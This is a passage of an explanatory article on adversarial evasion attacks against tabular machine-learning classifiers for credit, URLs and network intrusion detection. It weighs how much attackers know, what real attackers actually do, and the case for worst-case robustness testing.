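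The preprint describes the level B attacker as seeing only the model's yes-or-no decision, but MoEvA2 uses predicted probabilities. The test therefore gives the attacker more information than a lender would by telling applicants only "approved" or "declined".

At levels C to E, the attacker has to use a substitute model. Attacks made this way succeeded against the ordinarily trained URL and LCLD models even at level E, so keeping the model and its training data secret did not protect them. Adversarial training did protect them, except for VIME on LCLD. On CTU-13, no attack made on a substitute succeeded, even when the attacker had the full training set.

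Attacks made on substitute models failed completely without the rules, and Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge". But the experiment counts every invalid example as a failure, so this result is partly due to the scoring. Some of those examples might have worked against a system that doesn't check its inputs.

The conclusion also applies mainly to an attacker who writes rows directly. A borrower who edits the loan application gets the correct instalment without knowing the formula. Knowing the rules matters more when a system checks what the attacker enters. In the monitoring system that the preprint describes, a record that breaks a rule gets the same rejection as one that the model flags, so the attacker can't easily tell why a record was rejected.

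### What real attackers do

There is little sign that real attackers use the methods in these experiments. In their 2022 position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

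*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are blind changes, which need neither queries nor any knowledge of the model. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and operators don't design it to answer outsiders' queries.

This is useful evidence about method, but it doesn't show models are safe. A fraudster whose payments go through has no reason to explain how, so researchers could easily miss a successful attack. Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests they might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping those that work best. The study assumes the attack would otherwise work much like its own gradient-based one. MoEvA2 and the attack on IEEE-CIS payments also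 work without gradients, though both need the model's scores.

Real attackers may not bother with adversarial examples. For example, a thief whose payment is declined may find it easier to use another stolen card than to disguise the first one. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have other methods, and that it is unclear how the standard threat model, which measures accuracy on altered test records, applies to real deployments.

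### The case for worst-case testing

So little is known about attackers that there is good reason to test against the strongest one possible. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A test against a weaker attacker may stop being relevant if someone leaks the model or a fraudster learns how it behaves.

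Research on image defences supports this caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences made standard gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples those attacks seek. The paper concludes that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

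Domain rules also call for caution, because a list of them can include regularities that an attacker is free to break, and a test that enforces those regularities will miss possible attacks. If the lender's server accepts a term of 47 months, an attack that ignores the rule about terms is more realistic than one that obeys it.

An unconstrained attack may not be the worst case. On the LCLD network, MoEvA2 satisfied every constraint and still succeeded far more often than unconstrained PGD. Setting a perturbation budget for a worst-case test also requires a guess about the attacker. Changing a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars could exceed that budget.

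A model can also fail a worst-case test without being vulnerable in practice. A credit model might fail only on loans with the wrong instalment, which no applicant can submit if the lender calculates the instalment. Retraining the model to resist those loans could make it less accurate on real ones without protecting anyone.

A worst-case test can still enforce some rules, however. Kerckhoffs' principle covers what an attacker knows, and a borrower who knows the instalment formula still can't change the lender's calculation. A lender could therefore assume the attacker knows the model fully and still enforce the formula. The lender would keep the rule about terms only if the server checks it, and would no longer treat the highest income in the training data as a limit.
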